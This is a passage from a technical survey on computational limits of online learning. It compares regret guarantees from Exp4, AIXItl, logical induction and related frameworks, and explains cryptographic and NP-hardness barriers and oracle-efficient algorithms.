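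Under standard hardness assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can avoid this kind of computational burden for every class of polynomial-time policies. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) avoids the list of weights but assumes an optimization oracle for the class.

A learner can avoid fixing $\ell$ in advance by giving each $k$-bit program a starting weight of $2^{-k}$. If no program in the programming language is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1. In the proof, $\ln N$ then becomes $k \ln 2$. With $\eta = \sqrt{2/(KT)}$, the regret against any $k$-bit program is at most $(1 + k \ln 2)\sqrt{KT/2}$. Over a million rounds with two actions, this bound is about 7,900 for a 10-bit program and 70,000 for a 100-bit program. For a 1,000-bit program it is 694,000, which guarantees little. The previous section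 suggested this kind of guarantee for polynomial-time policies.

### AIXItl

Exp4 deals with problems in which actions don't affect later rounds. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, an agent for the general case, in which actions affect everything that follows. AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. It competes with programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle (one action and one observation).

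AIXItl requires each program to output a rating along with its action, because if it tested every program and compared the rewards, the programs would interfere with each other's results. The rating is an estimate of the future reward the program would collect, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on simple ones. A program that always output the highest rating would win every comparison, so Hutter admits only programs that come with a proof, in a fixed formal system and at most $l_P$ bits long, that their ratings are never too high.

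The agent first lists all strings of $l_P$ bits, checks which are valid proofs, and keeps the corresponding programs if they are short enough. In every cycle, it runs each of these programs on the history so far for at most $t$ steps and gives a rating of 0 to any that has not finished. It then takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as every admitted program, meaning that after every possible history its rating is at least as high as theirs. Its running time is of order $2^l \cdot t$ per cycle, after a setup of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. With $l = 20$ and $t = 10^6$, a cycle takes about $10^{12}$ steps, the same as the Exp4 learner above. The setup takes far longer, about $10^{64}$ steps even if proofs are limited to 200 bits, and proofs are normally much longer than the programs they are about.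 Hutter had already accepted the factor $2^l$ in his 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he noted that an agent without this overhead may not exist.

The theorem compares programs' ratings, whereas a regret bound compares rewards. The theorem's comparison therefore leaves out programs that act very well but have no short proof about their own ratings, and programs that can act quickly but need too long to justify a high rating. Hutter also points out that the agent may switch programs in the middle of a task. In chess, for instance, one player often finds it hard to continue another's strategy, so a better program might only be useful from the start of the next game. He calls proofs of value bounds that hold after finitely many cycles the major theoretical challenge for AIXI, and the AIXItl theorem does not provide such bounds.

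### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The reasoner's rivals are traders, which are programs that produce buy and sell orders each day in time polynomial in the day's number.

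A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays limited, considering every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far allow. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until someone proves the statement, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition for why this leads to good probabilities: if a polynomial-time method can find a pattern that the prices miss, a trader can make money from it.

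The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does the following every day:

1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, where $n$ is the number of the day. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget $b$, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars.
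3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which trader number $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can make at most a tiny profit.

Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Without that rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price.

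The weights also give a limit that resembles a regret bound. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the combined trader earns at least $2^{-k-b}$ times what the copy of trader $k$ earns, minus 2 dollars. If the combined trader's tiny daily profits add up to at most one dollar, the copy can never earn more than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. With a budget of one dollar, the limit is 48 dollars for the third trader and more than $10^{301}$ dollars for the thousandth, which no market would reach in practice.

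A limit on a trader's profit does not determine when a particular probability becomes accurate, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that nobody can compute this in general. Suppose a program could name, for every provable statement and every level below 100 percent, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. One could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. The search would eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise the price would eventually stay below some level under 100 percent, and seeing it there after the named day would show that the statement is unprovable. This procedure would decide provability for every statement, and logicians have long known that no program can do that.

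Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but give no definite figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The algorithm also makes no decisions, not even about which statements to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task.

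### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round the agent picks one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The reward for one option might be a very remote binary digit of $\pi$, and the reward for another might be 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, but a realistic agent can't, so it should take the 0.6 unless it has some way of predicting such digits.

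The rivals are hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. To be a boundedly rational inductive agent, an agent must also estimate its own reward each round and meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the total reward from these tests must fall further and further behind the total promised.

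For example, suppose the agent chooses in every round $t$ between a new digit of $\pi$ and a certain payment $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises $x_t$. It never fails a test, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, these hypotheses also pass their tests, so the estimate must eventually be at least about 1/2. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of the two amounts on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2.

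This criterion does not use regret, because Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of the options not taken undefined. One of their examples shows why that can help. Option 0 always pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses option 0 in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes option 0 earns 1/2 per round, and no deterministic agent can earn more. Yet its regret is also 1/2 per round if we hold the rewards fixed and count the 1 that option 1 would have paid. An agent that alternates between the options has a regret of only 1/4 per round, but it also earns only 1/4. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note the same ambiguity for adversaries that respond to the learner, since the standard comparison holds the rewards fixed although different choices would have changed them.

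Oesterheld and colleagues usually have the learner compete with all hypotheses that some program can compute in time of order $g(t)$, for a fixed function $g$. This sets the exponent in advance, although they say their results extend to more general classes. They show that computationally bounded agents can meet their criterion. But its guarantees hold only in the limit and cover only the reward in the current round, not the effect of a choice on later rounds. They believe there can be no theory of how an agent should best spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

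### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, asks how a reasoner with limited computing power should estimate the answer to a hard problem. The answer is fixed, but a reasoner who cannot work it out is uncertain about it, so Kosoy treats it as a random variable with an expected value. For a yes-or-no question on which no polynomial-time program does better than a coin toss, a natural estimate is 1/2. Roughly, an estimator is optimal if no polynomial-time alternative has a noticeably smaller average error over a given distribution of problems.

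Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some cases and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities. Their existence needs proof because a class of all polynomial-time policies can lack a best member. But the definition describes a good estimator for a family of problems, and it would take a further argument to derive a regret bound for an agent that has to learn from its own rewards over $T$ rounds.

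### Which of these give finite-time bounds

| Construction | Rivals | What it guarantees | Computing time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp4 | Any $N$ policies | Total reward close to that of the best policy | Order $N + K$ per round, plus running the policies | Regret at most $\sqrt{2KT \ln N}$ after $T$ rounds |
| AIXItl | Programs of $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle, with a proof of honest ratings | A rating at least as high as any rival's | Order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ once, then $2^l \cdot t$ per cycle | None for rewards |
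| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | No trader has unlimited profit at limited risk | Computable, with no stated limit | Uncomputable for individual statements |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Hypotheses computable in time of order $g(t)$ | Average reward no lower than the agent's own estimates, which hypotheses with a good record push up | Feasible for bounded agents | In the limit only |
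| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Polynomial-time estimators | Average error about as low as any rival's | Polynomial | No horizon |

Only Exp4 has a bound on lost reward after a given number of rounds. AIXItl's guarantee holds from the first cycle, but it covers ratings, not reward. Logical induction limits a trader's profit on every day, but the profit is in an imaginary market. Exp4's bound applies to a narrower problem, in which actions don't affect later contexts, and Exp4 still takes exponential computing time.

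## Why can no polynomial-time learner match every polynomial-time policy?

Exp4 needs exponential time because it keeps a separate weight for every policy. A cleverer learner might not need these weights, but cryptography gives strong reason to think that no learner can avoid exponential time when the comparison class contains all polynomial-time policies. A policy can contain a secret key that lets it compute its choices quickly, and a learner without the key cannot quickly predict them.

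### One-way functions and pseudorandom functions

A one-way function $f$ can be computed in polynomial time but is hard to invert. If $x$ is random, every polynomial-time program that receives only $f(x)$ has a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. "Negligible" means that for every $c$, the chance falls below $1/n^c$ once the input length $n$ is large enough. Multiplication of two large primes is a popular candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

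A pseudorandom function is a family of functions $f_s$, one for each $n$-bit key $s$. Anyone with the key can compute $f_s(x)$ quickly. A polynomial-time program without the key can query $f_s$ at any inputs, but it cannot distinguish $f_s$ from a table of independent coin tosses with more than negligible advantage.

Any one-way function yields a pseudorandom function. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to turn a one-way function into a generator that stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that no polynomial-time program can tell from random ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali used such a generator to build a function $f_s$ for each $n$-bit key $s$. The computation of $f_s(x)$ starts with the string $s$ and reads the $n$ bits of $x$ in order. For each bit, it runs the generator on the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 and the right half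 if it is 1. The first bit of the last string is $f_s(x)$. This takes only $n$ runs of the generator, although there are $2^n$ possible paths.

### The argument

Consider a contextual bandit with two actions, 0 and 1. The environment contains a hidden key $s$. In each round the context $x$ is a random $n$-bit string, and an action earns 1 if it equals $f_s(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The policy that always plays $f_s(x)$ runs in polynomial time and earns $T$ over $T$ rounds.

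Now take any polynomial-time learner and a horizon $T$ that is polynomial in $n$. We use the learner to test whether an unknown function $g$ is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Run the learner for $T$ rounds on random contexts, and pay it 1 whenever its action equals $g(x)$.
2. Pick one of the rounds at random.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the learner was right in that round, and "random" otherwise.

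If $g$ is truly random, its value on a new context is a uniformly random bit, so the learner is right with probability exactly 1/2. It can do better only on contexts it has seen before, and the expected number of those is at most $T^2/2^{n+1}$. For $n = 128$ and a million rounds, that is about $10^{-27}$. If $g$ is $f_s$ and the learner earns $1/2 + \epsilon$ per round on average, the test outputs "pseudorandom" with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$. The test runs in polynomial time because the learner does, so $\epsilon$ must be negligible if $f_s$ is pseudorandom. The learner's expected reward and regret are therefore both about $T/2$.

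This is an average over keys, so the regret is at least that large for some key. An efficient low-regret learner would need regret of at most $P(n)\,T^{1-\alpha}$ for every key, with $P$ a polynomial. At $T = (4P(n))^{1/\alpha}$, which is polynomial in $n$, this bound equals $T/4$, and no polynomial-time learner can meet it for every key.

This problem has a computational-statistical gap, meaning that polynomially many observations are enough to learn, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from them. There are $2^n$ keys, so Exp4's regret bound is $\sqrt{4Tn\ln 2}$, and its average regret falls below 0.1 after about $277n$ rounds, or 35,500 rounds for $n = 128$. But Exp4 would have to track $2^{128}$ policies, and at $10^{12}$ policies per second, each round would take about $10^{19}$ years.

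Better feedback doesn't help, since with two actions the reward of one determines the reward of the other. Letting the learner choose its contexts wouldn't help either, because the test can query $g$ anywhere. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the same argument for supervised learning, where the learner must output a rule that is accurate on new examples. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even with uniformly random examples and queries. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025), Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that hardness of learning follows directly from the definition of a pseudorandom function.

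### A larger budget for the learner

The learner's limited time budget may seem to be the obstacle, because in the hierarchy example from an earlier section, a somewhat larger exponent in the time bound was enough to compute answers that programs with smaller exponents could not compute.

When the environment hides a long enough key $s$, no polynomial amount of extra computation lets a learner match the policy that knows $s$. If one run of the generator takes $n^2$ steps, that policy takes about $n^3$ steps per decision. A learner with $n^{10}$ steps fails, and so does one with $n^{100}$, because pseudorandomness is defined against every polynomial-time algorithm. The definition only applies to large $n$. Up to $n$ of about 1,000, $n^{100}$ is larger than $2^n$, so the second learner could try all the keys, but it fails when the keys are longer. Giving the learner more computation by the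 constant factor $k$ in asymptotic bounded optimality, or by any polynomial factor, therefore does not make a regret bound against all polynomial-time policies achievable.

In this environment, a regret bound is a much stricter standard than bounded optimality. If the designer considers all $2^n$ keys equally likely, no polynomial-time program earns noticeably more than 1/2 per round on average, so a program that guesses at random is optimal up to a negligible amount. Its regret is still $T/2$, because regret compares it with a policy that has the right key built in, which the designer had no way to choose in advance.

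### How safe is the assumption?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P and NP differ, since a fast algorithm for NP problems would invert every function that is easy to compute. Most modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, including digital signatures and any encryption with keys shorter than the messages.

The converse is open. NP could be hard on typical instances even if one-way functions don't exist. Russell Impagliazzo called this possibility Pessiland, because people would have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor cryptography.

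Large quantum computers could factor quickly, so multiplication would not be a one-way function for them, but other candidates are believed to remain secure. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) uses a more general assumption, that one-way puzzles exist, to show that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can learn to predict arbitrary efficiently generated quantum data from polynomially many observations. A quantum computer can quickly produce a one-way puzzle together with its answer, but nobody can quickly find an answer from the puzzle alone, and even checking an answer may be slow.

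### If one-way functions do not exist

The argument has a converse, so one-way functions are more than a convenient assumption. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) considered a universal machine that reads random bits as a program and runs it for at most $T$ steps. Let $M_T(x)$ be the probability that the output starts with the string $x$. A program of $k$ bits is chosen with probability about $2^{-k}$, so strings with short, fast programs are more likely. One can then predict what follows $x$ by comparing the probabilities of its possible continuations. Impagliazzo and Levin called this universal extrapolation and stated that it is feasible on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

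*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) formally defines extrapolation in a way that makes its connection to one-way functions easier to see. Extrapolation is possible if, for every efficient randomised program, a fast algorithm can take the program's output and return random bits that could have produced it, with almost the same distribution as the true ones. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, we use this algorithm to find random bits that make the universal machine output the history so far, then let the machine continue. Finding such bits means inverting a function, and one-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

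Whether one-way functions exist also depends on how hard it is to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that they exist if and only if this length is mildly hard to compute for random strings. Assuming instead that the length is easy to compute, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a polynomial-time predictor for sequences from any unknown efficient source in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*.

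Impagliazzo and Levin did not publish the details of their proof. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied them and worked out what a learner could do in such a world. Suppose a fast program with a description of $d$ bits generates the data. The universal machine picks that program with probability about $2^{-O(d)}$, so it generates the same data with at least $2^{-O(d)}$ times the program's probability. Over $m$ rounds, the average error of its predictions, measured by relative entropy, is therefore at most of order $d/m$. The number of rounds needed grows linearly with $d$, as with Exp4, but here the learner runs in polynomial time.

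Hirahara and Nanashima use an example to show that an agent needs more than predictions. Suppose the correct answer is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. A learner that samples its answer from a perfect prediction is right with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$, whereas always answering 1 is right with probability 2/3. Their learner samples many possible outcomes and takes the action with the lowest average loss over them. In all but a small share of rounds, its expected loss is close to the lowest achievable by any action, given the context and the history. That minimum is a stronger benchmark than the best polynomial-time policy.

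The guarantee holds only when an efficient process generates the data, the learner sees the outcome of every round, and the learner's actions do not affect later rounds. The hidden description must also be of a kind that efficient processes produce. For other descriptions, the running time grows exponentially with their "computational depth", which is roughly how much longer a string's shortest description becomes when it must be quick to decode.

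So efficient low regret against all polynomial-time policies is possible only if no complexity-based cryptography works. Impagliazzo and Levin added that functions could in principle be hard to invert at some key lengths and easy at others, so cryptography might work at some lengths and efficient learning at others.

### Processes that a fast program can simulate

In *Learning with Simulators* (June 2026), Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues asked how much a learner gains from assuming that its surroundings are computationally bounded. In their setting, an unknown program generates the whole sequence of $T$ contexts in polynomial time $p(T)$, and the contexts may depend on one another in any way. The learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each context, then sees the true label. The labels come from a function $f^*$ in a class of finite VC dimension $d$, which nature fixes before generating the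 contexts. The learner can also call an optimization oracle that takes any set of labelled examples and finds a function in the class consistent with them, if one exists.

If the learner knew nothing about the process, even simple classes would be unlearnable. One is the class of thresholds, which answer yes for every number above some cutoff. An adversary can keep placing the next number in the interval where the learner is still uncertain. The learner of Voitovych and colleagues avoids this in three steps:

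1. It samples contexts from a universal simulator, a single program that imitates every fast process with some probability.
2. For each pattern of labels that the class can produce on these samples, it calls the oracle and builds a predictor.
3. It runs multiplicative weights on the predictors, as in the previous section.

A process with a $K$-bit program accounts for a share of at least about $2^{-K}/K^2$ of the simulator's output. A predictor that rarely errs on the simulator's data can therefore err at most about $K^2 2^K$ times as often on the real data. This explains the form of the regret bound, which is of order

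$$d \log T + d \cdot K^2\, 2^K$$

The regret grows with $T$ only through the logarithm. But for $K = 10$ the factor $K^2 2^K$ is 102,400, and for $K = 30$ it is nearly a trillion. If the learner may take exponential time, the second term drops to order $dK$.

The running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$, so the method is feasible only for small $d$. With a million rounds and $d = 5$, $T^d$ is already $10^{30}$. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for some classes, any learner that has only samples and such an oracle needs time exponential in $d$, so the problem isn't specific to their method.

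This theorem is consistent with the pseudorandom-function argument. Uniformly random contexts are the easiest process to simulate, and the difficulty there is entirely in the labels. For the class of functions $f_s$, a single call to the oracle would return the key, or another key that agrees with it on the data. The theorem therefore assumes the ability to do something that no polynomial-time learner can do if the functions are pseudorandom. It also needs the assumption that $f^*$ belongs to the class. Without it, a learner that only has samples of whole sequences cannot avoid regret proportional to $T$, even for thresholds.

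Several of these restrictions go away if the learner can query the simulator for how a sequence is likely to continue after a given beginning. The learner then runs in time polynomial in $T$ with a somewhat stronger oracle, and $f^*$ need not belong to the class. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$, where $D$ measures how far the simulator is from the true process in relative entropy. For the universal simulator, however, answering these queries is again universal extrapolation, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Answering them is feasible for some families, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the last one plus random noise.

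### Gaps in narrower online problems

A gap can arise even with a class less rich than all polynomial-time policies. In 1994 Avrim Blum found one that depends only on the order of the data. His class consists of long sequences of labeled strings. Given one string and its position, a program can quickly compute any later string and its label, but nobody can quickly go backwards. Kalavasis and colleagues describe how this affects learning in two settings. If examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner takes the earliest string in its sample and computes forwards from it. With 1,000 examples it can then label all but about 0.1 percent of new ones, on average. But an adversary can present the sequence from last to first. Every new string then comes before all those the learner has seen, and its label looks random to the learner.

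Blum's result concerned learners that make polynomially many mistakes. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) strengthened the contrast between learning from independent examples and learning online. If one-way functions exist, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn some class from independent examples while protecting the privacy of each example, but no polynomial-time online learner can learn that class with polynomially many mistakes. The same construction rules out every efficient low-regret learner. An agent may therefore face a much harder computational problem than a machine-learning system trained on shuffled data if its environment can react to it or merely presents data in an awkward order.

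Online sparse linear regression compares the learner only with linear rules that use a few features, but it is still computationally hard. As described earlier, Foster and colleagues proved this from an NP-hard problem, without needing one-way functions, and so answered a question Satyen Kale posed in 2014. They also showed that a learner with unlimited computing time can achieve regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, so the obstacle is computational. Polynomial-time algorithms can achieve low regret under some assumptions about the data. The algorithm in Li and Liao's *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (2025) needs only a "compatibility condition", which roughly requires that the other features cannot almost cancel the effect of the few important ones. This condition is weaker than the assumptions behind several earlier fast algorithms. Without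 such assumptions, even the regret achievable with unlimited time is not fully understood. Cao, Li and colleagues proved the first lower bound for it this October in *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret* (2026).

*Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, October 2026) concerns environments that change back and forth. In each round the learner picks a point in a $d$-dimensional space and then sees a loss function. The benchmark may switch points $k$ times, but uses only $m$ different ones. A mail sorter, for instance, might need one setting for business letters and another for Christmas cards. An ideal learner would learn each setting once and afterwards only detect the switches. Ignoring logarithms, its regret would be about $md + k$. A learner can achieve this by laying a fine grid over the space and treating each grid point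 as an expert, but the grid has exponentially many points. The known fast algorithms learn from scratch after every switch, which gives regret of about $dk$.

Assos and colleagues prove that fast learners cannot fully avoid this waste. Under their assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret noticeably below $k\sqrt{d}$, even with $m = 2$. Here are the sizes for $d = k = 10{,}000$, leaving out constants and logarithms:

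| Learner | Regret with two recurring settings |
|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 30,000 |
| Polynomial time, lower limit | 1,000,000 |
| Polynomial time, best known algorithm | 100,000,000 |

The assumption is the hypergraphic planted-clique conjecture. It concerns random hypergraphs in which each group of $r$ vertices is linked with probability 1/2, and which may also contain a hidden set of vertices whose groups are all linked. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time program can reliably tell whether a hypergraph contains such a set if the set's size is well below the square root of the number of vertices. Assos and colleagues convert the hypergraph into a series of loss functions. If it contains a hidden set, some sequence that alternates between two points gains a lot, so a learner with low regret must gain a lot too. If it doesn't, no learner is likely to gain much. The learner's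 total gain would therefore show whether the hypergraph contains a hidden set.

Unlike the gap for pseudorandom functions, this gap still allows efficient learning under Kosoy and Pathak's definition, because regret of order $dk$ is polynomial in the problem size and almost independent of $T$. The learner with limited computation time eventually succeeds, but it incurs more regret. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, the gap disappears because relearning after a switch adds little regret.

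### Trade-offs from NP-hardness

Planted clique and one-way functions are both assumptions about typical instances, whereas NP-hardness concerns only the worst ones. Blanc and colleagues derived a gap between data and computing time from NP-hardness alone. Their construction uses SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a logical formula. Each function in their class corresponds to one formula and returns 0 on most inputs. On inputs that contain its own formula and a number $i$, it returns bit $i$ of a longer string that encodes a satisfying assignment with an error-correcting code.

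The class has VC dimension 1. One informative example reveals the formula, and a learner with unlimited time can then search for the assignment. A polynomial-time learner can instead collect the bits of the assignment from about $n$ examples. If P and NP differ, it can't learn from only about $\log n$ examples, because we could use such a learner to solve SAT. We could invent the examples and run the learner on every possible combination of labels, since $\log n$ labels have only polynomially many combinations. For the right combination, the learner would produce a good approximation of the encoded assignment, which the code would allow us to correct and check.

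Blanc and colleagues extend the result to online learning, where a fast learner must make more mistakes than a slow one. The extra mistakes add about $n$ to the total regret, so this class still has an efficient low-regret learner. The pseudorandom-function argument rules out efficient learning with any amount of data, but NP-hardness seems insufficient to prove this. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove such a result unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

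### Classes with more structure

The pseudorandom-function argument applies to any comparison class that contains the functions $f_s$, including all polynomial-time policies, all polynomial-size circuits and, since neural networks can imitate circuits, all polynomial-size neural networks. It does not apply to classes too simple to compute pseudorandom functions, even when they are just as large.

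Parities are an example. The key is again an $n$-bit string $s$, so there are $2^n$ policies, but the correct action is now 1 if $x$ and $s$ share an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the current context is a bitwise sum modulo 2 of earlier contexts, the correct action is the sum modulo 2 of the correct actions for those contexts. Gaussian elimination can find in polynomial time which contexts to add. The learner guesses only when the current context is linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most $n$ times, so the learner makes at most $n$ mistakes even if an adversary picks the contexts.

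This relies on the answers being exact. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the best parity is still right 90 percent of the time, but a sum of 64 answers is right with probability only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ above 1/2. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy parities, and some cryptographic systems rely on there being none. Here too, Exp4 needs only on the order of $n$ rounds but takes exponential time.

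## What does an optimization oracle make possible?

Engineers regularly get good policies by fitting large neural networks to millions of labelled examples, although nobody can prove that this will work and there are cryptographic reasons to think it can't always. Theorists therefore often set the optimization problem aside. They assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that finds the best policy in a class for a given data set, and ask what a polynomial-time learner can do if each call to it counts as one step. They call such a learner oracle-efficient.

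In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for this assumption. First, learning online is at least as hard as optimising over a fixed data set, so a learner needs at least some method for optimising. Second, if a proof treats that method as a black box, the user can plug in whatever works, including a fast heuristic without guarantees, and benefit from any later improvement to it.

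### Forms of the oracle

The oracle takes a list of contexts with a cost for each action. For the letter sorter, the list might contain 1,000 images of envelopes, each with a cost of 0 for the correct bin and 1 for every other bin. One form of the oracle returns the policy with the lowest total cost. The learner can then run this policy on the next envelope.

A weaker form of the oracle returns only the lowest total cost, not the policy that achieves it. The learner can still learn what the best policy would do in the current context by making one call for each of the $K$ actions. In the call for action $a$, it adds the current context to the list, with cost 0 for $a$ and cost 1 for every other action. The action whose call returns the lowest total is the best policy's choice. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026)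 uses this method for bandit feedback.

The oracle also has to handle a range of costs, because the learner will add random noise to them. With two actions, Buzaglo and Hazan need only a routine that fits yes-or-no rules to labels between 0 and 1. Suppose "yes" should cost $w$ more than "no", and no such difference in the list exceeds $B$ in absolute value. Then the label $(1 - w/B)/2$ makes "yes" cost exactly $w/B$ more than "no", and dividing all costs by $B$ doesn't change which rule is best. Work on reinforcement learning often assumes a regression oracle instead, which fits a function that predicts rewards.

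### Following the leader, with noise

An adversary can exploit a learner that uses the oracle in the obvious way, by asking in every round for the policy with the lowest total loss so far and following it. Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and in the first round A loses 1/2 and B loses nothing. In every later round the adversary gives a loss of 1 to whichever policy is ahead and 0 to the other. The lead is always 1/2, so each loss of 1 puts the other policy ahead, and the learner loses 1 in every round after the first. Over $T$ rounds, A and B each lose about $T/2$, so the learner's regret is about $T/2$.

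Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which James Hannan proposed in 1957 and Kalai and Vempala popularised in 2005, makes the choice less predictable. In each round it does the following:

1. Take each policy's total loss so far.
2. Add a fresh random number to each total.
3. Follow the policy with the lowest sum.

If the random numbers in the example are uniform between 0 and 100, a lead of 1/2 is small compared with the noise, so the learner follows the leader with probability 0.505. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is about 50 instead of the 5,000 it would be without noise.

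With the right noise, this method is the same as multiplicative weights. Give policy $j$, with total loss $L_j$, an alarm clock that rings at time $E_j e^{\eta L_j}$, where $E_j$ is a random number from the standard exponential distribution. The chance that a particular clock rings first is proportional to its rate, $e^{-\eta L_j}$, which is exactly the weight of the policy. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$, the first clock to ring belongs to the policy with the lowest value of

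$$L_j + \frac{\ln E_j}{\eta}$$

A learner that adds $(\ln E_j)/\eta$ to each policy's total loss and follows the leader picks each policy with the same probability as multiplicative weights would, without computing any weights.

This alone saves no time, since it takes $N$ random numbers for $N$ policies. The oracle could not use them anyway, because it accepts only data. Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning*, therefore put the noise into the data. Their learner uses a fixed set of $d$ contexts, and in each round it does this:

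1. For each of the $d$ contexts, draw a random cost for every action from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero.
2. Add these $d$ fake rounds to the record of real ones.
3. Call the oracle on the combined record and follow the policy it returns.

The noise on a policy is the sum of the fake losses of the actions it would choose. With 100 contexts and two actions, 200 random numbers can perturb up to $2^{100}$ policies, and the learner calls the oracle once per round.

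The regret of such a learner has two parts. Syrgkanis and colleagues call the first part the error, which is the expected difference between the highest and lowest total fake loss of any policy. If the learner could include the current round in its call to the oracle, its regret would be at most the error. The second part, stability, arises because the learner must act before the round is over. It is the sum, over all rounds, of how much more the learner's policy loses than the policy it would have picked if the oracle call had included that round. More noise raises the error and lowers the stability term.

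Fake data helps only if it gives competing policies different noise. If policies A and B make the same choices in all $d$ contexts, they get the same noise, and the adversary can still exploit the learner's switching between them.

### The square-root limit

No method is efficient for every class, even with an optimization oracle. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) considers $N$ experts whose losses may be unrelated. The learner can call an oracle that returns the best expert for any weighted list of the adversary's moves, and a subroutine that returns one expert's loss against one move. Hazan and Koren prove that the learner still needs a total running time of at least order $\sqrt{N}/\log^3 N$ to keep its average regret below 1/16.

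They also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It takes time of about $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^2$ to reach average regret $\epsilon$, while multiplicative weights takes about $N/\epsilon^2$. For $N = 2^{1000}$, the oracle reduces the time from roughly $10^{301}$ steps to $10^{150}$. If the experts are programs, a learner with a given amount of computing time can compete with programs about twice as long. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, a single oracle call on a number of examples proportional to $\log N$ is enough.

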